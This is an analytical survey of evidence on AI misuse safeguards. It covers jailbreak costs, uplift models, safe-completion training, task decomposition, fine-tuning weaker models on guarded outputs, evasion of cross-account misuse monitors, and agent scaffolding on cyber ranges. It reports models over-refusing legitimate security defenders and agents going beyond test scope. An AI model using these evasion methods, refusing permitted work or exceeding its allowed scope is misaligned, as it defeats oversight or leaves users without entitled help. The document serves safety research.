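FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, measures the difficulty in money instead of hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the cost of reliably getting four models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, though other jailbreaks might work on them. The gap matters for displacement, where attackers refused by one model switch to a weaker one, because $300 is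 a hundredth of the budget that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice.

### From hours of effort to deterred attempts

Whether seven hours is a lot depends on how long a would-be attacker will keep going. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* identifies this missing link between scores and levels of risk as the main gap in safeguard testing. Without that link, a measurement is of little use for a decision. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues is one attempt to fill the gap. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit.

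The developer first asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that represent a realistic route to harm. A paid team then tries to get useful answers while the safeguards are on. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model gives. The result for each team member is a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent.

The developer tests bans separately because actual bans would keep interrupting the team. It tells team members when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty to their score. A second team estimates the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks, using expert judgement for anything that would be illegal to try. Bans then count as extra hours on the same curve. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer, however, and report no measured curve.

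The developer next puts the hours into an uplift model. For each situation (no assistant, an unguarded assistant or a guarded one), the expected yearly damage is:

*risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the expected damage from a success. The function *f(t)* describes how much time people are prepared to spend, and *p(t)* is the probability that someone who spends time *t* succeeds. The integral averages the chance of success over patient and impatient people. (In the paper, the formula for risk with no assistant uses the unguarded assistant's *p(t)*, apparently a misprint.)

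Safeguards enter through *p(t)*, because they make the same progress take longer:

*p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)*

*Q* is the number of requests a person makes per day with the unguarded assistant, so *r* requests take *r/Q* days. The test curves give *E(r)*, the extra time needed to get those requests past the safeguards. A person who would have had a 20% chance of success after 60 days without the safeguards reaches 20% after 60 days plus *E(r)* with them.

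This example uses invented numbers to turn this into an estimate of deterrence. Suppose 100 people a year start a project that needs 60 requests, made one a day, and 40 of them would keep going for the full 60 days. If safeguards add a day to every request, the project takes 120 days. If only 10 of the 40 would keep going that long, safeguards have deterred the other 30, or 75% of those who would have finished.

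Now suppose one of them could find a universal jailbreak in three days and use it for everything. The project takes 63 days, and perhaps 38 people finish, so the safeguards have deterred 5%. Both sets of safeguards might block the same share of attempts on the first day, but one requires extra work for every request and the other requires it only once.

This suggests that AISI's seven-hour figure is not reassuring by itself. Seven hours is about one working day, and even a novice who needed ten times as long would lose only about nine working days. Safeguards deter much more if the novice can't find a universal jailbreak at all, or if the provider keeps finding and blocking the ones in use. The bans and rapid repairs may therefore matter more than how hard it is to find the first jailbreak.

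Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They acknowledge that some are false but think a developer can make all of them conservative. Several treat attackers as isolated from one another, with a fixed number of attempts per year and each attempt independent of the rest. But one person can publish a jailbreak that helps every attacker at once, and the publicity may attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. The proposal partly accounts for this by letting the test team use any jailbreaks in circulation, but it doesn't allow for a surge in attempts.

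Another assumption is that people make the same requests in the same order, only more slowly. They may switch to a weaker model for whatever the assistant refuses, as researchers did in one real case. They may also choose requests that look innocuous, which *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) identifies as a way to get substantial uplift from a model with safeguards. A test set of openly harmful requests would overstate the delay for people who choose innocuous-looking ones.

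The formula for the guarded assistant also sets no minimum chance of success. If safeguards added enough delay, it would give a lower chance than working with no assistant, and uplift would be negative. This is unrealistic because people can stop using an assistant that slows them down. A developer could correct this by keeping *p_guarded(t)* at or above the chance of success with the best alternative, which may be an open-weight model with its refusals removed.

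The model also assumes that AI affects risk only by saving time. If an assistant made a more damaging attack possible, *D* should rise too. The model also fixes the number of requests that help a person each day. This may suit someone doing laboratory work, but it is less plausible for software that can use hundreds of answers an hour.

People's patience is probably the weakest input, because it comes from experts' judgement. In the invented example, if 30 people instead of ten would keep trying for 120 days, the first set of safeguards deters 25% instead of 75%, even though the safeguards haven't changed. Clymer and colleagues call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

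In the last part of the safety case, the developer keeps testing after release and has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access if the forecast risk approaches the limit. In one simulation, every safeguard fails at once, but risk takes three months to cross the limit because people still need time to finish their projects. A month is fast enough in that case but would be far too slow for an attack that takes a few days, a problem Clymer and colleagues leave unsolved.

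### Judging the answer instead of the user

Refusal training teaches a model to decide from the question whether the user means harm. This works badly for dual-use questions, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows OpenAI's o3 fully answering a technical question about setting off fireworks but refusing the same question when it was worded more suspiciously, even though the information was equally dangerous both times.

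OpenAI's alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer. The model first learns from examples to choose among a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers safer alternatives. It then practises on safety-related questions, and for each attempt receives a reward:

*reward = helpfulness × safety*

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A seriously unsafe answer gets no credit, however helpful it is. An abrupt refusal gets little because it is unhelpful, but a refusal that includes a reason and points to something useful can score well.

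Yuan and colleagues compared models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training, gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use questions and 10 points on openly malicious requests. But GPT-5 Thinking was also newer and more capable, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the new training.

A second comparison changed only the safety training. Safety on dual-use questions again improved, while safety on malicious requests stayed about the same overall. Human reviewers, who looked only at prompts about illegal activity, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. The figures for GPT-5 and o3 were 90% and 85%. The training itself therefore probably improved safety, but by less than the gain from o3 to GPT-5.

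The failures also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders judged 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. In the controlled comparison on the same prompts, the two kinds of training were equally safe, and the new kind scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

Partial answers make a model's willingness harder to measure. One model might answer a tenth of harmful requests in full, while another always gives a tenth of the useful detail. Both could score 0.1, but a person who keeps asking may eventually get a full answer only from the first. Counting refusals would miss this difference and would also penalize a model for giving harmless general advice.

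The prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT use, so these results don't show how long safe-completion training would hold against an expert. OpenAI has kept the approach, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of safe completions by agents as well as in chat.

### What legitimate users lose

Refusals don't fall evenly, so a refusal rate of 0.05% on all traffic can hide a heavy burden on a small group. Suppose one request in a thousand comes from a legitimate biologist or chemist working near a forbidden subject. If all the blocked requests were theirs, the classifier would be refusing half their requests. The real share is surely lower, since some requests are blocked correctly. There is still some reason to look for such a burden, because Cunningham and colleagues found that their check on internal activity flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers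 did.

Models already refuse security workers far more often. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) reports research by the AI company Scale on 2,390 real interactions from a US student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, and the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software. They refused no requests about reading system logs, a task that involves little language associated with attacks.

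Campbell found that the models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse when a request contained words associated with attacks. When the researchers removed statements that the work was authorised, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The models seem to have treated a claim of permission as a sign of danger. This has some justification, since anyone can type the same claim, but it means that honest users are refused more often when they explain that they have permission.

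These refusals can cause harm if they delay a defender in stopping an attack. An estimate of how much harm refusals prevent should subtract that harm, but nobody appears to have measured it. Attackers using the same hosted model would meet refusals too, so Campbell goes too far in writing that they face no equivalent constraints. They can, however, switch to an altered open-weight model without asking an employer's permission. The competition data contains no requests from criminals, so it can't be used to estimate how many of the wrongful refusals a provider could remove without helping them.

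Better classifiers may reduce the problem, but attackers and defenders will sometimes send identical requests, which no amount of training on the text can separate. Campbell proposes that providers establish authorisation through a signal from the system rather than the wording of a prompt. A provider that had already verified a customer's identity could then answer questions it would refuse from a stranger.

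## Testing whether harmless-looking requests add up to harmful help

A model that correctly refused every harmful request could still contribute to a harmful project. In some projects, the hard parts are harmless on their own and the harmful parts are easy. An attacker can get help with the hard parts from a strong hosted model and use a weaker model without refusals for the rest. Researchers call this task decomposition, and attackers have used it in real operations. Unlike a jailbreak, it doesn't make the model break its rules, so training the model to follow them more reliably may not help.

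Task decomposition lowers the estimate of how much harm refusals prevent. In the earlier worked example, the hosted model refused a person, who then switched to an open-weight model and reached 0.45, so refusals prevented about half of the original uplift of 0.52. That example assumed the person used only one model at a time. If using the two models together took them to 0.60 (also an invented number), their uplift would be 0.40, and refusals would have prevented less than a quarter of the original uplift.

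### The first systematic test

In 2024, Jones and colleagues paired three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 with five weaker open-weight models on 300 harmful coding tasks that the Claude models nearly always refused. GPT-4 judged whether the resulting code worked and was harmful in the intended way.

| Weak model | Best score alone | Score with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4% |
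| Llama 2 70B | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |

Claude 3 Opus scored zero by itself. Llama 2 70B scored 2% when it attempted each task whole and 3.3% when it worked through the parts without help, so dividing the work helped very little unless the stronger model did some of it.

People usually quote the 43% result, but the gain varied so much that an estimate for one pair of models is a poor guide to another. Mixtral's rise from 25% to 31% is small enough to be due to chance. Mistral 7B started from almost the same score and doubled it, so a weak model that already does well can still gain a lot. Llama 2 13B gained little, presumably because it couldn't make good use of the stronger model's work.

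The result means that a model can have a refusal rate near 100% and still be substantially misused. The refusals may still have prevented some misuse. How much depends on how well Claude 3 Opus would have done without them, which Jones and colleagues didn't measure. If it would have scored 90%, refusals prevented more than half of the uplift over Llama 2 70B alone. If it would have scored 50%, they prevented only about 15%.

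### Questions that models actually refuse

A test of refusals needs questions that models refuse, and many misuse tests don't have them. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that two versions of Claude answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a leading multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and hacking. WMDP can measure capability, but it can't show whether refusals work or whether someone has got round them. Dividing up its questions avoided almost no refusals, because the model would have answered the originals anyway, and it made the answers less accurate.

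Brown and colleagues therefore built their own test of 50 biology questions. They kept a question only if a safety-trained model refused it, weak models usually got it wrong, and several strong models that were willing to answer it gave the same answer. About 1% of the questions they generated met all three conditions. They then used a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5 7B, to send harmless-looking requests to stronger models and work out an answer from the replies.

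| Strong model | Correct when asked directly | Correct through harmless-looking requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 46% |
| o3 | 31% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 82% |

These gains are large, but partly because the researchers chose questions because weak models got them wrong, which lowers the starting score. A fairer baseline is the 28% to 33% that Qwen scored when it handled every step itself. Against that baseline, GPT-5 added about 20 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 50, although Gemini answered most of the questions directly anyway.

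The GPT-5 result is the most worrying for refusal training. The best of four jailbreaks got only 19% of the answers out of GPT-5, compared with 51% for harmless-looking requests. If developers keep getting better at stopping jailbreaks, more of the remaining misuse will probably come through harmless-looking requests. GPT-5 refused about half of these requests, so its training still gave some protection. A developer could make it refuse more of them, but it would then also refuse more people with ordinary reasons for asking.

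The gain also depends on how well the weaker model does alone. Qwen3-235B, a much stronger open-weight model, scored 73% both alone and with help from GPT-5. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 34% to 71%, but it started low partly because of refusals, which a misuser could remove. As open-weight models catch up with hosted ones, combining them should matter less, mainly because the open-weight model will be dangerous enough without help.

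Brown and colleagues found a smaller gain in cybersecurity. The models refused fewer direct questions there, so there was less withheld help to recover. This test had only 15 questions, so a single answer moved the score by almost seven points. I wouldn't read much into the exact size of the difference from biology.

### Training a weaker model on harmless answers

Someone who divides up a task has to keep going back to the hosted model, which gives the provider repeated chances to notice. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, tested an approach that needs the hosted model only at the start. They trained open-weight models, with refusals already removed, on a stronger model's answers to harmless chemistry questions. They then tested the trained models on eight tasks related to chemical weapons and calculated how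 much of the gap to the stronger model the training had closed:

*share of gap recovered = (trained model − original model) / (strong model − original model)*

Each term is a score on the harmful tasks, and the strong model is scored without its safeguards. If the original model scores 1, the strong model 3 and the trained model 1.8, training has recovered 40% of the gap.

Llama 3.3 70B closed 38.8% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training on chemistry textbooks, or on the weaker model's own answers, gave a small gain or made the model worse. The stronger model's answers therefore seem to have supplied something the public textbooks did not.

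With answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus, the same Llama model recovered 71.1% of the gap, still measured up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than Claude 4 Opus. A better hosted model can therefore make an existing open-weight model more dangerous without answering a harmful question. A developer testing its open-weight model before release would have to allow for this, since the weights will still be available when better hosted models come out.

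Kaunismaa and colleagues also directly estimate how much of the gain refusals prevent, which the other two studies do not. Training on harmful answers recovered 50.9% of the gap, while training on a comparable set of harmless answers recovered 33.7%. A safeguard that withheld all the harmful answers and none of the harmless ones would therefore have removed about a third of the gain, which is useful but far less than a near-perfect refusal rate would suggest.

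Adding classifiers didn't reduce how much a model gained from training on harmless answers. Anthropic's original classifier system refused 99.92% of the harmless chemistry questions in one set, which would make it nearly useless to a chemist. Kaunismaa and colleagues then used a different set of harmless questions, and the model trained on the system's answers recovered 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% when the harmless answers came from a model without classifiers. Later classifiers refuse far fewer legitimate requests, but because they target harmful content more precisely, they should be even less likely to block harmless questions like these.

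Answers from other areas of science recovered much less of the gap, so a provider might need to restrict only the subjects closest to a weapon. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest vetting the people who want detailed help in those subjects. Monitoring could also help, because this kind of training takes thousands of answers, and providers already watch for rivals collecting answers in bulk to copy their models. They would have to notice in time, because banning the account does not affect a model already trained on the answers.

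### Looking across requests and accounts

A filter that reads one request at a time has little evidence of misuse when each request looks harmless. Brown and colleagues measured this using AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. A standard safety filter scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the requests from divided tasks. Training it on examples of both raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

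Reading the whole conversation gives a monitor more evidence. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested this on simulated conversations with AI agents. When they allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless conversations, most monitors flagged between 78% and 96% of the harmful tasks that had been split into smaller requests. But in only 14% to 50% of cases did the first flag come after the agent's first harmful step and before it finished the task. Most of the other first flags came before that step.

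An early flag can still prevent the harm, so the lower figures understate how much protection the monitors give, but the provider would be interrupting someone on thin evidence. Most of the models that Pramod and colleagues used as monitors also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. They count these flags as false alarms, which is debatable because a refused request may help predict what the user will try next. Still, blocking a conversation that was about to end in a refusal prevents little by itself.

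People can also spread a task over several conversations. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) found that a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks, while one that kept a running list of what a user had obtained across sessions caught 75.0%. A simpler detector that picked out the most suspicious messages from the user's history caught 72.0%, so most of the improvement came from looking across sessions, not from keeping the list. Magnet's detector works only if the user keeps one account and experts have already listed the components of the harm.

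About 95% of Magnet's flags were correct, but misuse is much rarer among real users than in a test where half the scenarios are attacks. If Magnet's test was split that way, its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 3.6% of harmless users. At the same rates, a provider with a million users, 100 of them misusers, would catch 75 misusers and wrongly flag about 36,000 other people. A flag alone is therefore too weak to justify a ban, but a provider could use flags to choose which accounts to check more closely.

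Brown and colleagues had a similar problem with a monitor that kept each user's most suspicious requests. Its AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger of two models, but when they set a monitor of this kind to catch 90% of misusers, fewer than one in five of its flags were correct.

A user can evade a monitor that tracks each account separately by spreading requests across several accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that groups similar activity from different accounts and sends only suspicious groups to a model for closer review. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of simulated cyberattack campaigns, compared with 55% for a standard monitor with the same false-positive rate. It also caught them earlier and added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. In two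 months of adversarial testing, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused versions of the same jailbreak across accounts.

That false-positive rate was 1.47% of harmless conversations, roughly thirty times the share of real traffic that Anthropic's newest classifier design refused. The two figures come from different kinds of traffic, but the gap is still large enough to matter. The monitor's advantage also narrowed as the volume of harmless traffic grew very large, and its developers say it "does not solve" the problem.

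The results are worse if the provider can't tell that accounts belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten policies in that situation and found that all of them either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many legitimate requests. Better analysis of the text can't fix this, just as it can't distinguish attackers from defenders who send identical requests, but identity checks can help.

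Monitoring users across sessions and accounts reduces their privacy. A provider can filter a single request and then discard it, but to follow a user across sessions, it must keep their conversations under a stable identity. If it compares accounts, one customer's activity can affect how it treats another. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and warn against treating their detection scores as proof that it is ready for real traffic. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that identity checks also reduce both privacy and access. Someone with a good reason to stay anonymous, or without the right documents, could lose a useful service.

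### How much the results say about real harm

All three studies of combining models relied heavily on automated grading. In the main experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4 was the only judge of whether the code worked, though the jump from 3% to 43% is too large for a few grading errors to explain. Another of their experiments avoids this weakness because the researchers labelled sexually explicit images themselves, without knowing which model or pair had made them. The pair succeeded on 14% to 54% of prompts, depending on the type of scene, while neither model alone exceeded 12%.

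Kaunismaa and colleagues checked their grader more carefully. It agreed with human chemical weapons experts on 88% of comparisons between answers, while always preferring the longer answer gave 72% agreement. But when the researchers put mistakes into good answers, the grader caught only about half of them. In chemistry one mistake can ruin the whole procedure, so an answer that looks better may be no more useful to an attacker. Counting technical keywords instead raised the measured recovery for the same trained model from 38.8% to 61.5%, but their tests showed keyword counts to be much less reliable.

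The tasks were artificial too. Models wrote the coding tasks and the biology questions, and a biology answer counted as correct if several strong models agreed on it. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the people whom the pair of models was trying to manipulate, so that experiment is weak evidence about persuasion. Artificial tasks are less of a problem for comparing models on the same test, but the percentages don't measure how often a real attack would succeed.

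The most serious objection is that the user still has to know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, put the pieces together and carry out the result. In the first two studies a weak model did some of this work, which shows that a user may not need much knowledge to get finished text or code. No one attempted the harmful task in any of the three studies.

Active Site's laboratory trial comes closer to testing this, although it wasn't designed to test task decomposition. Its novices gained little from asking harmless-looking questions, partly because many still chose the wrong materials. The people who benefit most probably have some training, as most participants in Amazon's planning trial did.

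Code is different because a user can run it, see that it fails and ask again. Combining models is therefore likely to help more with computer crime than with laboratory work, even though Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured the larger gain in biology. Their test checked only whether answers were correct and included no laboratory work.

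## Measuring what agent tooling adds

An agent can run the code it writes, see that it fails and try again without waiting for a person. To measure how much the scaffolding contributes, researchers keep the model the same and change its tools, its memory, the number of attempts it gets or the way several copies share the work. They then compare how often it succeeds at the same tasks. They can also test different models in the same scaffold.

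Many of the best experiments come from computer security, where software can check whether an attack worked. The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines, take a long chain of steps to get through.

### One model in several scaffolds

The most realistic comparison took place on a working university network of about 8,000 machines. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in the network, under the university's rules for such testing. Participants earned points for how serious and technically difficult their findings were.

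OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS, an elaborate scaffold the researchers had built, 38.6 with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and 19.4 with a research agent called CyAgent. It beat five of the ten professionals with ARTEMIS, two with Codex and none with CyAgent. Part of the difference was how long each agent kept working. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while ARTEMIS worked for the full ten hours that counted.

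ARTEMIS's advantage disappeared on capture-the-flag challenges. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of them with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attributed to chance. They hadn't expected much gain, because ARTEMIS gives the model no new security knowledge and mainly helps it plan and keep working on long tasks. An evaluator who tested only short challenges would have concluded that scaffolding adds almost nothing.

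Refusals can distort this kind of comparison. Two other agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the university task and found nothing, although the same underlying models worked without refusing in ARTEMIS. Their results reflect unwillingness, so counting them as tooling failures would exaggerate how much ARTEMIS adds to capability.

Extra attempts are another source of error. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five coding agents, all using the older model GPT-4o, on 300 software problems. The best agent solved 147, and at least one of the five solved 184, but all five solved only 52. The paper treats the 37 problems that the best agent missed but another solved as room for better scaffolding. This probably overstates the room for improvement, because five agents get five attempts, and running the best agent five times would also have solved some more by luck. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence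 (CSI)* (2026) likewise finds that a combination of security agents beats any single one with the same model, though the paper tests its own system.

A larger token budget has a clearer effect. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after their budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, so the cost would stop few attackers. However, the agents needed a memory tool to keep track of such long runs.

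### Several models on the same ranges

AISI also runs successive models through the same ranges. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to build and has no deliberately planted way in. The last two rows below come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and the other results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

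| Exercise | Model | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower, another AISI range | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | No attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs |
| Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% on average |
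| Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios | GPT-6 Astra | 59% on average |

With ten attempts each, the gap between three successes and six could easily be chance, unlike the jump on Zero Energy. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for that test, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get from them.

Once every run succeeds, the success rate can't be used to measure further progress. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 to solve Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about two and a half times as many attempts with the newer model, a volume uplift that success rates don't include.

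Even "the same model" needs a precise definition. Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower only after AISI received a newer version with the same name.

Results from other ranges support the same conclusion. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports success rates of 41% to 100% on networks without defenders and identifies the model's capability as the dominant factor. AISI's ranges are private, but *AgentCyberRange* (2026) provides eight open ones, with 156 machines in total, so other researchers can compare systems under the same prompts and budgets.

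The most striking before-and-after result is the hardest to interpret. In RAND's trial, people using 2025 chatbots had up to eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges. Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same challenges to Claude Code with two 2026 models, and it solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. But the models were newer, an agent had replaced the chatbot, and the novice no longer did most of the work. Testing the 2025 models in the agent, and giving people the 2026 models as chatbots, would show how much each change mattered.

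### Why the two effects interact

Tools are worth only as much as the model can do with them. Ten extra hours are wasted on a model that loses track after one, and a model that plans well can't show it in a scaffold that stops after 20 minutes. The scores from the university network give a rough picture of this:

| Scaffold | With GPT-5 | With Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| CyAgent | 19.4 | 23.6 |
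| ARTEMIS | 53.2 | 95.2, with several other models directing the work |

Changing the model added about 4 points in CyAgent and 42 in ARTEMIS. The gain attributed to each change therefore depends on the order in which they are made, as it did with safeguards. Starting from GPT-5 in CyAgent, switching to the ARTEMIS scaffold adds 33.8 points before the model change and 71.6 after it.

Multiplying by a fixed factor doesn't fit these scores either. ARTEMIS multiplied GPT-5's score by 2.7, and the same factor would have taken Claude Sonnet 4 from 23.6 to about 65, well short of the bottom-right system's 95.2. The comparison is rough, because that system used several models and each score appears to come from a single run. Still, it is a good reason not to apply a scaffolding factor measured on one model to another.

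A simple scaffold may be good enough for ranking models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites Ndzomga's comparison of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which changing the scaffold made scores harder to predict but left the rankings stable. Estimating misuse requires the actual scores, however, and AISI acknowledges that its shorter tests understate what models can do because they use a simple scaffold and a low token limit.

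### Do better models need less scaffolding?

On software repair, the choice of scaffold seems to matter less for newer models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of tasks depending on the scaffold. For the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was 73.2% to 77.6%.

Some narrowing is inevitable because a model that already solves three-quarters of the tasks has less room to improve. But switching from the worst scaffold to the best eliminated 30% of failures for the older model and only 16% for the newer ones, so limited room to improve doesn't explain all of the narrowing. Part of the remaining gap comes from mixing two versions of Opus. With Opus 4.5 alone, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code reached 76.8%, and a far more elaborate one reached 77.6%.

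Tests of agents that operate a computer also show large gains for weaker models. In *AgentSynth* (2025), a scaffold that helps the model plan and check its work roughly doubled the success rates of two weaker models on the easiest tasks. Those models still did poorly on hard tasks, and even the strongest model with the scaffold had only modest success at the highest difficulty level.

*Harness Engineering* (2026) suggests that the first few tools generally raise success steeply and further tools add little. The paper calls this "a guiding intuition" and doesn't measure it, but the software-repair results fit this pattern.

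In the cyber evidence, however, newer models gained more than older ones from a larger token budget. A likely explanation is that scaffolding helps in two ways. Some of it makes up for a model's weaknesses, for example by reminding it to plan, and better models need less of this help. Other parts, such as network access, the ability to run code and a long time to work, let a model do things that it couldn't do by reasoning alone, and better models make more use of them.

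Better models can also supply some of their own tooling. On Zero Energy, the two successful models built or repaired tools as they went, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. If this continues, a plain agent framework will give an attacker most of the benefit of a specialised one. An estimate that assumes only skilled groups can build good scaffolding would then understate what less skilled attackers can do.

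### A study in which scaffolding hardly matters

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three scaffolds. The October version, which excludes some faulty records, attributes 0.5% of the variance in safety scores to the scaffold and 15.1% to the choice of benchmark. The earlier preprint put these figures at 0.4% and 19.3%. The scaffold's small share could easily be read as showing that scaffolding is unimportant.

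These numbers are weak evidence about capability, mainly because the study didn't measure it. The benchmarks used single questions, not long tasks, to test social bias, truthfulness, flattery and whether a model refuses the right requests. Only one scaffold had tools: a calculator, a text search limited to the question itself and a scratchpad. The model used any of them in only about a quarter of cases. None of the scaffolds could search the web or break into computer systems.

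A large effect can also account for a small share of the variance. Suppose half of all attempts use a tool that raises success from 40% to 60%. The tool would account for only 4% of the variance in pass-or-fail results, because most of the variation is among attempts with the same tooling. In Gringras's data, a scaffold that divided questions into parts lowered safety scores by 7.3 percentage points, yet scaffolding accounted for half a percent of the variance.

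Averaging across models also hides opposite effects. On the flattery benchmark, the same scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. Much of the damage from that scaffold also seems to be an artifact of the question format, because splitting up a multiple-choice question usually removed the answer options. Gringras concludes that developers should test safety in each configuration they use. This is sensible advice for assessing a model's willingness, but it leaves open how much tools add to an attack.

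### Where limits on tools can be enforced

A model uses a tool by writing a request, for example to open a web page, and the software around it carries out the request and returns the result. Whoever controls that software controls the tools, and someone who misuses a model through a freely available agent framework controls the software themselves.

| Limit | Provider runs the model and the tools | Provider runs the model, user runs the framework | User runs an open-weight model |
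|---|---|---|---|
| Tool permissions | Provider can block the action | Provider can only refuse to write the request | User decides |
| Caps on long runs | Provider can cap sessions and accounts | Provider can cap accounts | Only hardware and money set a limit |
| Logs of tool use | Provider can record everything | Provider sees requests, and the results sent back to the model | Developer sees nothing |

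Tool permissions are strongest when the provider runs the agent's tools. A provider that runs the agent's browser, for example, can block particular sites or cut off the internet entirely. Telling the agent what is off limits is much weaker, because it depends on the model following instructions. In a July 2026 test described by OpenAI, AISI gave agents live internet access so that they could download tools, and its instructions named several systems as out of scope. AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol.

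When customers use their own agent framework, the provider has to rely on refusals. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk. Most customers avoid these extra refusals, but the approach works only if the provider correctly identifies the higher-risk accounts.

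Caps on long runs would prevent some misuse, though perhaps not much. AISI's results suggest that cutting the token budget from 50 million to 10 million would put about 8% of its tasks out of reach. Caps also become less effective as models get faster. A 24-hour limit would have stopped at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy, but at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's would have finished in time. Because agent software can save its progress between sessions, a cap would have to cover an account's total use, which would also restrict companies that run agents on large software projects. Strict caps seem easier to justify for unverified accounts than for everyone.

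Logs of tool use are good evidence because they record what an agent did as well as what someone asked about. They can only prevent misuse if someone acts on them quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a provider that reviewed its logs once a day could find the attack already over. Automated monitoring can respond sooner, but following users across sessions produces false alarms and reduces privacy. Agent logs may be especially sensitive because they can contain the customer's own files.

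None of these limits applies once users run an open-weight model on their own machines. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can still apply them, but its customers can leave. Restricting agent frameworks would achieve even less, because an agent written in 100 lines of code can work well.

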